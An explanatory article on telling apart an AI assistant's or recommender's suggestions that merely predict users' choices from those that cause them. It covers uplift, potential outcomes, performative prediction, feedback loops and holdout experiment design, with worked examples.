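# Measuring whether an AI assistant's suggestions predict users' choices or cause them

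## What is the difference between predicting a choice and causing it?

AI assistants and recommender systems (the software that ranks products in an online shop or films on a streaming service) propose options to people, such as a restaurant, a running shoe or a date already filled in on a form. Any option that an assistant names, ranks or pre-fills counts as a suggestion, whether or not the user asked for one. Companies commonly judge suggestions by how often users accept them, but that count includes both users who would have picked the same option without help and users who picked it because the assistant suggested it. The assistant at most predicted the first group's choices, but it caused the second group's. Causing a choice is not in itself harmful, since a suggestion can inform or help someone as well as steer or manipulate them.

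In an invented example, a restaurant assistant suggests one restaurant to each user who is planning an evening out, and 30% of them book it. Without the suggestion, 24% of the same users would have booked the same restaurant. The 30% is the acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users take up. The 24% is the baseline rate, the share of users who would choose the option if nobody suggested it. The difference of 6 percentage points is the uplift, the average causal effect of the suggestion.

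### Two outcomes for one user

Suppose Maria is one of these users. Y(1) is 1 if she would book the restaurant when the assistant suggests it, and 0 if she wouldn't. Y(0) is defined the same way for when the assistant makes no suggestion. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) her potential outcomes, and the effect of the suggestion on Maria is Y(1) − Y(0). *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) traces the formal use of potential outcomes to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced them for randomised experiments in 1923.

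Nobody can observe what Maria does both with and without the suggestion on the same evening. If she gets the suggestion, Y(0) describes an evening that did not happen. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He also addressed the idea of trying both in turn. Flicking a light switch on and off shows its effect on a lamp only if the lamp would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the lamp had been flickering all evening, the inference would fail. The assumption is even harder to justify for Maria. If the assistant stays silent this Friday and suggests the restaurant next Friday, she may by then have eaten there, heard about it from a friend, or run out of money.

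*Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) compares a recommender system to a doctor, who sees how a patient fares under the chosen treatment but never how the same patient would have fared under another. The paper concludes that recommending is primarily a matter of acting, and is fundamentally different from regular supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples.

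The way round the problem is to give up on Maria and settle for an average. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between two averages:

uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0) = 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06

The two averages on the right can come from different groups of people, as long as the groups are comparable. An experimenter can make them comparable by withholding the suggestion from users at random. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the difference for a single user and item "uplift", but in practice analysts can estimate only the average difference.

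An effect is also relative to an alternative. Holland insisted that "A causes B" nearly always means that A causes B compared with some other condition, even if it is just "not A". The 6-point effect compares the suggestion with no suggestion. If the alternative had been a different restaurant in the same spot on the screen, fewer than 24% might have booked the original one, and the effect would have been larger even though the assistant did the same thing for its users.

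### Why a popular suggestion can have a small effect

*CausCF* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a made-up example in which the product with higher acceptance has lower uplift. A shopper buys shampoo with 95% probability if the shop recommends it and 90% if it doesn't, an uplift of 5 percentage points. For a Nintendo Switch games console, the probabilities are 50% and 10%, an uplift of 40 points.

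| Suggestion | Chosen if suggested | Chosen if not suggested | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Games console | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Restaurant | 30% | 24% | 6 points |

A system that ranks by likelihood of purchase recommends the shampoo, although recommending the console produces eight times as many extra sales. The restaurant suggestion is accepted less than a third as often as the shampoo but has slightly more uplift. Uplift can't exceed the acceptance rate, so a high acceptance rate makes high uplift possible but guarantees almost nothing else.

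Marketers faced this problem with direct mail before they faced it online. *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 paper from Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy that promotes the measurement of uplift, distinguishes people who are likely to buy if they get a mailing from those who are likely to buy *only* if they get it. Its main case is a North American bank that mailed customers about a high-value product. In a trial on about a tenth of its customers, roughly 1.1% of those who got the mailing bought, against 0.9% of a control group. The bank then used the trial data to train a model to predict who would buy after a mailing, and mailed the 30% of customers with the highest scores. They bought no more often than the controls. The model had identified buyers, as intended, but they would have bought without the letter. The consultancy altered the figures slightly for confidentiality and had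 a product to recommend, so the case is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### Four types of user

Users fall into four types, depending on whether they would book the restaurant if the assistant suggested it and whether they would book it otherwise. The names of the types come from marketing. A persuadable books only if the assistant suggests the restaurant. A sure thing books either way, and a lost cause books in neither case. The remaining users, whom Stochastic Solutions calls "sleeping dogs", book only if the assistant doesn't suggest it.

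People of that last type do occur in practice. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), report that a mobile phone operator's campaign to keep customers from leaving raised departures from 9% to 10%. Customers whom a company expects to lose are often already dissatisfied, and a call can remind them to leave. With the restaurant assistant, a user might think the suggestion is a paid advertisement and book elsewhere on principle.

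The effect of a suggestion is +1 for a persuadable, −1 for someone it puts off, and 0 for everybody else. Uplift is therefore the share of persuadables minus the share of people put off, and more than one mix of users fits the restaurant figures:

| Type | Books if suggested | Books if not | Share in mix A | Share in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | yes | no | 6% | 10% |
| Sure thing | yes | yes | 24% | 20% |
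| Lost cause | no | no | 70% | 66% |
| Put off by the suggestion | no | yes | 0% | 4% |

Both mixes give 30% acceptance, a 24% baseline and 6 points of uplift. Even a perfect experiment that measured only the acceptance and baseline rates could not distinguish the mixes, because doing so requires knowing how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within each person.

Some statisticians distrust the potential-outcomes approach for this reason. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) holds that Holland's problem is "not truly fundamental" and arises only because the approach posits a pair of values that no one can observe together. This objection doesn't affect average uplift, which only compares how people behave under two conditions, but it does apply to the four types, which are defined by the unobservable pair. Defining the types by probabilities avoids most of the problem.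 Stochastic Solutions places each customer on a chart by two probabilities, of buying with the mailing and of buying without it, and persuadables are those for whom the mailing raises the probability substantially. On that chart, the shampoo buyer is close to the sure things and the console buyer is among the persuadables.

### How a suggestion can cause a choice

Uplift measures how much a suggestion changed behaviour, but not how. Economists have debated the same question about advertising. Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that consumers with fixed tastes who knew every price and quality would have no reason to respond to an advertisement, so a theory of advertising has to relax some assumption. One view is that advertisements change tastes, and another is that they inform people about which products exist, what they cost and how good they are. A third is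 that tastes stay stable and people value the advertisement along with the product, for instance because it lends prestige. Bagwell reads the evidence as showing that none of these views holds in every setting. For assistants, it helps to distinguish five ways a suggestion can affect a choice: it can draw attention to an option, inform the user, persuade them, save them effort or change their tastes.

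Whether users notice an option matters especially for chatbots, because someone who asks one for a running watch may see only three brands, without the others a shop would display. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) describes language models as "emergent choice architects", which assemble a small set of options that no manager selected. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people who used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to someone with no recent recorded interest in it, the chance of a Google search for that brand within a week was 7.2%, against 2.9% in comparable earlier weeks. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures this kind of traffic. The recommendations were also not randomised, so some of those users may already have been growing interested in the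 brand.

Randomised experiments on older recommender systems disagree about how much of a recommendation's effect comes from getting people to notice an item. In a field experiment at an online bookseller, *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* found that personalised recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4%, largely by changing which books they considered. The experimenters randomised only the recommendations, however, so they had to infer how much consideration contributed. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) tested exposure and recommendation separately on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. The researchers randomly divided each user's 750 most recommendable films into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It only asked users how good they expected films from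 the second group to be, which brought those films to mind without endorsing them. It left the third group alone. Over six months, the more than 1,000 users watched 1.2% of the films in the untouched group. Exposure alone added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added 1.8.

Most of the effect at MovieLens therefore came from something other than getting films noticed. Aridor and colleagues have good evidence that it came from information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them less unsure and moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction. A survey question may draw less attention to a film than a place on the home page does, in which case the result understates the effect of getting films noticed. MovieLens users may also know more films than bookshop customers know books.

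*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 529 participants, in which informing people and persuading them had different effects. A language model wrote explanations for recommended products, all of which contained the same verified fact about sustainability. When the explanation stated the fact plainly, people chose the sustainable option no more often than chance. When it emphasised the good consequences or mentioned what other people do, the odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled. The recommender and the fact were the same throughout, so the wording caused the difference. Informing and persuading aren't perfectly separate here, because what other people do is also information.

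Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets that compared opting out of a pre-selected option with opting in to it. Where the choice was yes or no, pre-selection raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. They considered three explanations: accepting the default is easier, people read it as advice (endorsement), or they treat it as something they already have (endowment). Defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment, so a booking form with the restaurant already filled in may act as a recommendation as much as a convenience.

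A change of taste is the strongest claim of the five. Economists who hold the "persuasive view" of advertising claim that it changes tastes. This goes further than the persuasion in the sustainability studies, which may have changed a single choice without changing the person's values. The restaurant's 6-point uplift could come from any of the routes, because someone who was glad to learn the restaurant existed adds as much to the uplift as someone who booked because the button was there.

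### A changed choice and a changed preference

A choice effect is a change in what the user picks when the assistant makes a suggestion. A preference effect is a change in what the user wants that remains when there is no suggestion. If Maria books a Thai restaurant because the assistant named it, but returns to her usual pizza the next week without a suggestion, the suggestion had only a choice effect. If a month of such bookings leaves her wanting Thai food even when no assistant is involved, the suggestions also had a preference effect. A return visit to the restaurant isn't enough to show a preference effect, because she may want the same food as before and have only learned where to get it.

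People's tastes also change without an assistant, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change the assistant caused. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares preference shifts under a recommender with the "natural" evolution of preferences without it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalises the comparison to any baseline policy, meaning a rule for how the system would otherwise have behaved, and adds that culture and a person's stage of development affect which baseline is appropriate. This follows the same logic as comparing Y(1) and Y(0), but the outcome is what the person later wants rather than tonight's booking. The comparison requires measurements over a longer time, with the suggestions switched off.

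The baseline can also include the assistant's earlier influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that a repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Some of the 24% who would book the restaurant unprompted might do so because the same assistant praised it in the spring. The uplift of tonight's suggestion correctly excludes them because they are sure things tonight, even though the assistant influenced their choice earlier.

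### When one suggestion does both

An assistant can correctly predict a choice and also cause it. If Maria is a persuadable, an assistant that expected her to book on seeing the suggestion was right, and the suggestion also caused the booking. Radcliffe and Surry compare two kinds of model. A conventional "response" model estimates the probability that a customer with given characteristics buys if treated. An uplift model estimates that probability minus the probability that the same kind of customer buys if left alone. The conventional model can be accurate about both sure things and persuadables. Radcliffe and Surry complain that the word "response" implies a causal link, which such a model never tests.

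Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. A video site that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, and the display makes a click more likely. They divide the error of such a model into two parts:

error after deployment = error on people as they were + change in error because people now behave differently

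A model can do well on the first part by *learning* what people already tend to do, and on the second by *steering* them towards behaviour that fits the forecast. Suppose, as a simplification, that the restaurant assistant forecasts a booking for every user. If users don't see the forecast, it is wrong for 76% of them. If the assistant turns the forecast into a suggestion, it is wrong for 70%. The 6-point gain in accuracy is the uplift. An engineer who looked only at the error rate after launch could not tell this gain from one that came from knowing the users better.

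## Why can records of accepted suggestions not answer the question?

An assistant's log typically contains what it suggested, who received each suggestion and whether they accepted it. An analyst can use this to calculate the acceptance rate and check how well the assistant predicted each user's choice. But for people who received a suggestion, the log contains only Y(1). It contains Y(0) only for people who received none, and they can't serve as a comparison group because assistants don't choose at random who gets a suggestion.

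### Suggestions go to people who are already interested

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. The shopper might well have searched for a hat anyway, because people who want one product also tend to want the product recommended beside it. They call this problem correlated demand. Counting clicks therefore credits the recommendation with visits that would have happened without it. The overcount could be large, because Amazon relies on these correlations to generate its "Customers who bought this also bought" list.

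Sharma and colleagues found in the browsing logs of 2.1 million users that about 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations, though they estimate that at least three-quarters of the clicks they studied would have happened anyway. For shoes and clothing, over half of visits came through recommendations. This could be because shoppers discover more shoes than books that way, or because someone looking at one pair of shoes was already going to look at several, and the click counts fit both explanations.

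A sudden jump in clicks is not much better evidence. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television in January 2013, many people visited its Amazon page, and some clicked through to his older books. But the interview may have made them curious about all his books, and they could then have found the older ones by searching.

Comparing users who got a suggestion with users who didn't can make a suggestion with no effect look effective. In the restaurant example from the previous section, suppose a fifth of users are regulars. Without any suggestion, 80% of regulars and 10% of other users would book, which gives the same 24% baseline as before. Now suppose the assistant suggests the restaurant only to regulars, and the suggestion has no effect. The acceptance rate is still 80%, and the booking rate is 70 percentage points higher among users who got the suggestion than among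 those who didn't.

Now suppose those users were not regulars, only 10% of them would have booked unprompted, and the suggestion raised this to 80%. The log would be the same, and a forecast of 80% for users who get the suggestion and 10% for the rest would be equally accurate in both cases.

### Two models that produce the same records

Following each user for longer does not show whether suggestions cause choices. Suppose an assistant suggests Thai food every Friday, and a log records which Fridays each user accepts. If users who accept once keep accepting, the first acceptance may have started a habit, or they may have liked Thai food all along. Both explanations can produce the same log.

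In Model A, tastes are fixed. Each user has a probability p of accepting, which stays the same every Friday whatever they ate before. The value of p varies between users and follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, has an average of a/(a + b), and whose shape depends on a and b. If a and b are both 1, all values of p are equally common.

In Model B, all users start identical, but each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. This is a Pólya urn. Each user has an urn that starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones. Each Friday the user draws a ball at random, accepts the suggestion if it is red and declines if it is black, then puts the ball back with an extra one of the same colour.

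Take any particular sequence of n Fridays with k acceptances. In Model A, a user with taste p produces it with probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The Beta(a, b) curve has height pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b), where B(a, b), the Beta function, is the area under pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. Averaging over all users adds the exponents together:

probability in Model A = ∫ pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ dp / B(a, b) = B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

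In Model B, the sequence accept, accept, decline has probability

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × b/(a + b + 2)

For accept, decline, accept, the same numbers appear above the line in a different order, and the product doesn't change. In general, only the number of acceptances matters:

probability in Model B = [a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] × [b(b + 1)…(b + n − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)]

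The two formulas are equal because of a property of the Beta function. Raising the first argument of B(a, b) by one multiplies its value by a/(a + b), the chance of drawing red from an urn with a red and b black balls. Raising the second by one multiplies it by b/(a + b), the chance of drawing black. Going from B(a, b) to B(a + k, b + n − k) one step at a time therefore multiplies B(a, b) by the probability of each draw in turn.

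With a = b = 1 and two Fridays, the probabilities are easy to check:

| First Friday, second Friday | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | average of p² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| Accept, decline | average of p(1 − p) = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Decline, accept | average of (1 − p)p = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| Decline, decline | average of (1 − p)² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

In both models, two-thirds of the users who accept on the first Friday accept again on the second, compared with one-third of those who declined. In Model A, this is because some users already liked Thai food more than others did, and they were more likely to accept on both Fridays. In Model B, all users liked it equally before the first Friday, and their responses that day changed how much they liked it.

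Recording more Fridays doesn't help tell the two models apart. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that the share of red balls in each urn approaches a limit, and that these limits follow a Beta(a, b) distribution across urns. So after a few years, each user in Model B looks like someone with a stable taste, and these apparent tastes have the same spread as the real ones in Model A. Forecasts don't separate the models either. After k acceptances in n Fridays, the chance of another is (a + k)/(a + b + n) in both, so the best possible forecaster for one is also the best for the other.

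### Taste differences and the effect of past choices

Economists met this problem when studying unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured, and past unemployment is only a sign that someone is prone to it. Under true state dependence, being unemployed itself raises the chance of later unemployment, so an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would be less likely to be unemployed later. Model A is pure heterogeneity and Model B is pure state dependence.

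The distinction matters for policy because a short-term job programme has lasting benefits if unemployment causes later unemployment, but its benefits end with the programme if some people are simply more prone to unemployment than others. Similarly, a month of Thai suggestions would keep influencing users after it ended in Model B but not in Model A. State dependence doesn't require a change in taste, since Heckman's definition also covers changes in prices and constraints.

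Heckman notes that the exact tie depends on the urn gaining as many balls after a black draw as after a red one. If accepting instead added a red ball and declining added nothing, then starting from one ball of each colour, accept-then-decline would have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, but decline-then-accept would have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With fixed tastes the two orders are always equally likely, so we could use a large enough log to reject Model A. Pemantle calls it "a stroke of luck" that the order of draws in Pólya's urn doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Habits in real life probably don't follow Pólya's rule exactly, so the perfect tie is a special case.

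But this solution works only if tastes are fixed. Heckman describes another urn whose contents change at random over time, regardless of what the user draws. Past choices then help to predict future ones without causing them, and the order of choices matters. In the extreme case, every user could arrive with all their future choices already settled, and any log would be consistent with this. An analyst therefore has to rule out some kinds of changing taste by assumption before inferring anything about cause from the order of choices.

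Heckman made such assumptions in a study of married women's employment from 1968 to 1974. Among women aged 45 to 59, past work made later work more likely, even after he allowed for unmeasured differences between the women. Among those aged 30 to 44, the effect was weak. Methods that handled these differences poorly greatly overstated the effect of past work. Counting clicks errs in the same direction, by overstating the effect of suggestions.

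### Changing early suggestions at random

An experimenter can separate Models A and B by changing what happens on the first Friday. Suppose the assistant pre-fills a Thai booking for a random half of users and a pizza booking for the other half, and everyone keeps what they are given. On the second Friday it treats all users alike. With a = b = 1, the shares who choose Thai food on the second Friday are:

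| First Friday | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| User freely chose Thai | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| User freely chose something else | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Experimenter assigned Thai | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Experimenter assigned pizza | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Assigning the first meal at random breaks its link to the user's taste, so the gap disappears in Model A. It remains in Model B, where the first meal itself caused it. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar intervention on an urn, in which someone secretly swaps a drawn ball for a white one. The person running the urn doesn't know about the swap and adds balls by the usual rule, so the swap changes how the urn develops from then on.

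The table assumes that an assigned meal builds a habit as well as a chosen one, which may not be true if the user barely looked at the booking. Real suggestions also sway only some people. If the first suggestion raised the share choosing Thai food by 6 percentage points, Model B would imply a difference of only 2 points a week later, and detecting it would take many users.

### Forecasts that make people easier to predict

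In both models, the accuracy of the forecasts influenced nobody. In a deployed assistant, the forecast often determines what the user sees, so it can change the choice it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, set out a theory of such "performative" predictions in 2020.

Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction every model m has its own distribution D(m), which describes how people behave when that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the behaviour it gives rise to:

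performative risk of m = average error of m on data from D(m)

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a biased coin, which can also model an assistant's users. Half the users lean towards an option and half lean away from it. If a forecast has no influence, 70% of those who lean towards the option choose it. If the forecast has influence, that share rises by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%. The reverse holds for users who lean away. These percentages are illustrative values put into the paper's formulas. The error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0.

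| Forecasting model | Forecast for users who lean towards the option | Share of them who choose it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users never see its effects | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Same forecast, now with influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error after launch | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The best-scoring model forecasts 83%, but only 77% of these users go on to choose the option. The model still scores best because its inflated forecast pushes users further from an even split, which makes their choices easier to predict. This improves the score more than the error in the percentage lowers it.

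Ordinary retraining doesn't lead there. A company that notices 74% of users choosing the option will raise its forecast to 74%, which moves behaviour to 74.8%, and so on until both reach 75%. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors call a model at this point performatively stable, and prove that retraining reaches such a point if behaviour responds mildly enough to the model and the error measure meets some technical conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be a bad one, with an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. A company that instead launches several versions and keeps whichever scores best with live users is choosing by performative risk, and may pick the version that steers people most.

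The stable model's influence on users is hard to detect from its records. It forecasts that 75% of users will choose the option, and 75% do, so it passes the usual test of a probability forecast, calibration, perfectly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that influence outcomes and still pass a large set of calibration tests, including tests within subgroups of people. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because the public would react to them. Perdomo's result shows that forecasts can be calibrated even when people react to them, and that someone looking only at the resulting data might conclude that the model is "just a great predictor".

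Perdomo also gives an extreme case of steering, in which the probability of an outcome follows the forecast but is one percentage point closer to 50%. A forecaster who always stays near 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variation in outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.25. One who always forecasts 100% is right 99% of the time, with an error of 0.01. The people are the same in both cases, and nearly all of the second forecaster's accuracy comes from influence.

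Predictions can also become wrong because people learn of them, a case that the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes. If users resented an assistant's suggestions, making them would lower its accuracy, so high accuracy after launch does not prove that the assistant steered users either.

### Feedback loops that amplify preferences

The urn and the coin leave out an important feature of real recommenders, which also choose their next suggestions based on how users responded to the last ones. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, modelled this loop at Facebook. Their recommender scores every item for each user and picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. Their main assumption is that recommendations shift users' tastes slightly, so that users come to like a recommended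 item a little more if it suits them and a little less if it doesn't.

Under that assumption, preferences never settle if nobody intervenes. In simulations, the probability that a user likes an item rises towards 1 if they were initially inclined to like it and falls towards 0 otherwise. The effect is stronger when the recommender chooses items less randomly and keeps showing the top-scoring ones.

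The result depends heavily on how the drift works. In Pólya's urn, each new ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills, so users end up anywhere between 0 and 1 rather than at the extremes. Pemantle describes a variant in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. In the very long run this urn always returns to an even split, although most people would expect one colour to take over. If each Thai meal gave people a slight appetite for something different, the forecast of ever-narrower tastes could be wrong for the same reason.

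Bhagat and colleagues also ran an experiment on a large video service, showing fewer videos with borderline nudity to users who had been seeing a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. This is good evidence that these users were getting more of the videos than suited them, but the experiment didn't test whether the recommender had changed their tastes. Even if a recommender didn't change users' tastes at all, it would still narrow its suggestions as it learned what each user liked, and its acceptance rate would still rise.

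## How does withholding suggestions at random reveal their effect?

A company can measure the baseline rate by withholding a suggestion from a random group of users, called a holdout, and counting how many choose the option anyway. Because chance alone decides who is in the holdout, it has roughly the same mix of regulars and newcomers as the group that sees the suggestion. If the two groups' booking rates differ by more than chance would explain, the suggestion caused the difference.

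### Running a holdout

For the restaurant assistant, a holdout could work like this:

1. A user starts planning an evening out, and the assistant picks the restaurant it would suggest.
2. The software draws a random number that decides whether the user sees the suggestion.
3. The software records the restaurant, the time and the result of the draw, even if the user saw nothing.
4. A week later, an analyst counts how many users in each group booked the restaurant that the assistant had picked for them.

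With the figures used so far, the two booking rates would be 30% and 24%.

The count in step 4 has to include bookings by phone or through another website. If the company counts only bookings that users make by tapping the suggestion, users in the holdout have nothing to tap, so their rate is zero and the apparent uplift is 30 points, which is just the acceptance rate. Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, proves more generally that the causal effects of two recommenders can be compared by what users do with all items, but not by what they do with only the recommended items.

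Both groups have to be measured over the same period, and it has to be long enough to distinguish extra bookings from earlier ones. For example, a suggestion might only lead someone to book this Friday instead of next Friday. This would look like an extra booking in a one-week trial, but not in a one-month trial.

### Recording suggestions that nobody saw

Step 3 is easy to leave out, because software doesn't normally record suggestions it didn't show. Suppose a company switches suggestions on for a random half of its users, and only one user in ten starts planning an evening out during the trial. The analyst knows which tenth of the first half saw a suggestion, but without step 3 can't tell which users in the other half would have seen one. Comparing the users who saw a suggestion with everyone in the other half would bring back the problem from the previous section, because people who are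 planning an evening out differ from people who aren't.

The safe option is to compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other. Statisticians call this intention to treat. It estimates the effect of having suggestions switched on, whether or not a user ever got one:

intention-to-treat effect = share of users who would get a suggestion × uplift among them = 0.10 × 6 points = 0.6 points

This is the right figure for a company that wants to know what the feature does across all its users. But it is hard to measure, because the nine-tenths of users who would never get a suggestion add random variation and no information. If 24% of them also book the restaurant, the company needs about 80,000 users in each half to detect the effect reliably. If it had recorded the suggestions it withheld, 8,500 would be enough.

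Advertisers used to solve this by showing the control group a charity advertisement wherever the real one would have appeared. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) explain in *Ghost Ads* why this stopped working. In their example, the shoemaker Christian Louboutin shows the control group an advertisement for rescuing sea turtles. Modern advertising platforms use data on clicks to choose who sees each advertisement, so they show the shoes to people who like fashion and the turtles to people who like nature. The people who see the shoes therefore have different interests from the people who see the turtles, and comparing their purchases doesn't isolate the effect of the shoe advertisement.

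A "ghost ad" is a record that the platform would have shown the advertisement to someone in the control group. The platform runs a simulated auction that includes the Louboutin advertisement and notes whether it would have won. The user sees the winner of the real auction, which leaves the Louboutin advertisement out.

On Google's advertising network, this ran into a further problem. A website can reject an advertisement after the platform has picked it. The platform sees these rejections only in the treatment group, so its ghost ads would include people who would never have seen the real one. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran the simulated auction for both groups, tagged everyone it picked out, and compared the tagged users:

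effect on people who saw it = (outcome of tagged treatment users − outcome of tagged control users) / share of tagged treatment users who saw it

If the restaurant suggestion failed to load for a tenth of the tagged users, for example, the tagged group's overall booking rate would be 5.4 points higher than the holdout's, and dividing by 0.9 would recover the 6 points. Leaving out the users who didn't get the suggestion would be a mistake, because the analyst can't leave out the matching users in the holdout.

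Johnson and colleagues tested the method with an online sports shop that advertised to people who had recently looked at its products. Such people often buy without any advertising. Among 566,377 tagged users, the advertisements raised the number of purchases by 12%. An intention-to-treat analysis gave similar estimates, but their variance was 5.9 to 16.4 times as large, so it would have needed about that many times as many users to be as precise. Johnson's co-author Nubbemeyer worked at Google, which sells these advertisements, but the agreement between the two methods makes the result more credible.

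Only the first suggestion to each user is strictly comparable between the treated and holdout groups. Some treated users respond to it, and the platform then changes what it shows them. An analyst therefore shouldn't compare treated users who saw five suggestions with holdout users who "would have seen" five, because the treated users' behaviour helped determine how many they saw.

### Randomising users, requests or items

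In a trial that randomises by user, people in the holdout get no suggestions for the whole period. This shows how suggestions affect people over weeks or months, including any habits they form and whether they eat out more overall, so it is the natural design for studying preference effects. But some people book far more restaurants than others, with or without suggestions, and Sato notes that a trial needs many users for these differences to even out.

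If the software randomizes each request separately, Maria might get a suggestion this Friday and none the next. The trial then measures the effect of one more suggestion on people who already use the assistant. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise, but this Friday's suggestion may still influence Maria next Friday, which is one of several ways holdouts can fail.

A company can also randomise by item, so that the assistant is allowed to suggest some restaurants to Maria but not others that suit her equally well. This shows whether suggesting a restaurant makes people more likely to choose it, but not whether suggestions make them eat out more, because every user gets some. Also, when a suggestion moves a booking from a withheld restaurant to a suggested one, the withheld group loses a booking and the suggested group gains one, so the gap between them grows by two.

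Sato proposes an item-level method for comparing two recommenders. It merges their lists for each user, shows a random selection, and counts what the user does with both the shown and unshown items. In simulations, this method needed fewer users than giving each recommender its own group.

The draw need not give every item or user the same chance, as long as the software records the chances. Take the example from the previous section, in which a fifth of users are regulars, 80% of regulars and 10% of other users book the restaurant, and the suggestion has no effect. Suppose the assistant shows the suggestion to regulars with a probability of 90% and to others with a probability of 20%. Out of 1,000 users:

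| | Saw the suggestion | Booked | Did not see it | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 regulars | 180 | 144 | 20 | 16 |
| 800 others | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |

Among users who saw the suggestion, 47% booked, compared with 12% of the rest. To correct this comparison, the analyst divides each number of bookings by the probability of being in that column. The users who saw the suggestion then represent 144/0.9 + 16/0.2 = 240 bookings per 1,000 users, and those who didn't represent 16/0.1 + 64/0.8 = 240. The estimated uplift is zero, which is correct. A company can therefore keep giving most people what it thinks is the best suggestion and still measure the effect. But if the assistant always showed the suggestion to regulars, weighting couldn't correct the comparison, because there would be no regulars without the suggestion to count.

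### What to show instead

Users in the holdout have to see something, even if it's only an empty space, and the choice determines what the trial measures.

| What holdout users get | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | The effect of making the suggestion at all |
| A random restaurant | The effect of suggesting this restaurant and not just any restaurant |
| The most popular restaurant | What is gained by tailoring the suggestion to the user |
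| The assistant's second choice | What would change if the assistant could no longer suggest this restaurant |

Showing nothing works well as a comparison for suggestions that users didn't ask for. But if someone asks a chatbot where to eat, silence looks like a fault, and the user may ask elsewhere. A random restaurant takes up the same space on the screen, so comparing it with the assistant's usual choice separates the effect of which restaurant is suggested from the attention that any suggestion gets. However, a bad enough random suggestion could put people off the assistant and make its usual choice look better than it is.

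Many studies of recommender systems compare personalised suggestions with a list of popular items. Aridor and colleagues object that the personalised items also suit the user better, so the comparison does not separate the effect of recommending an item from the effect of a better match.

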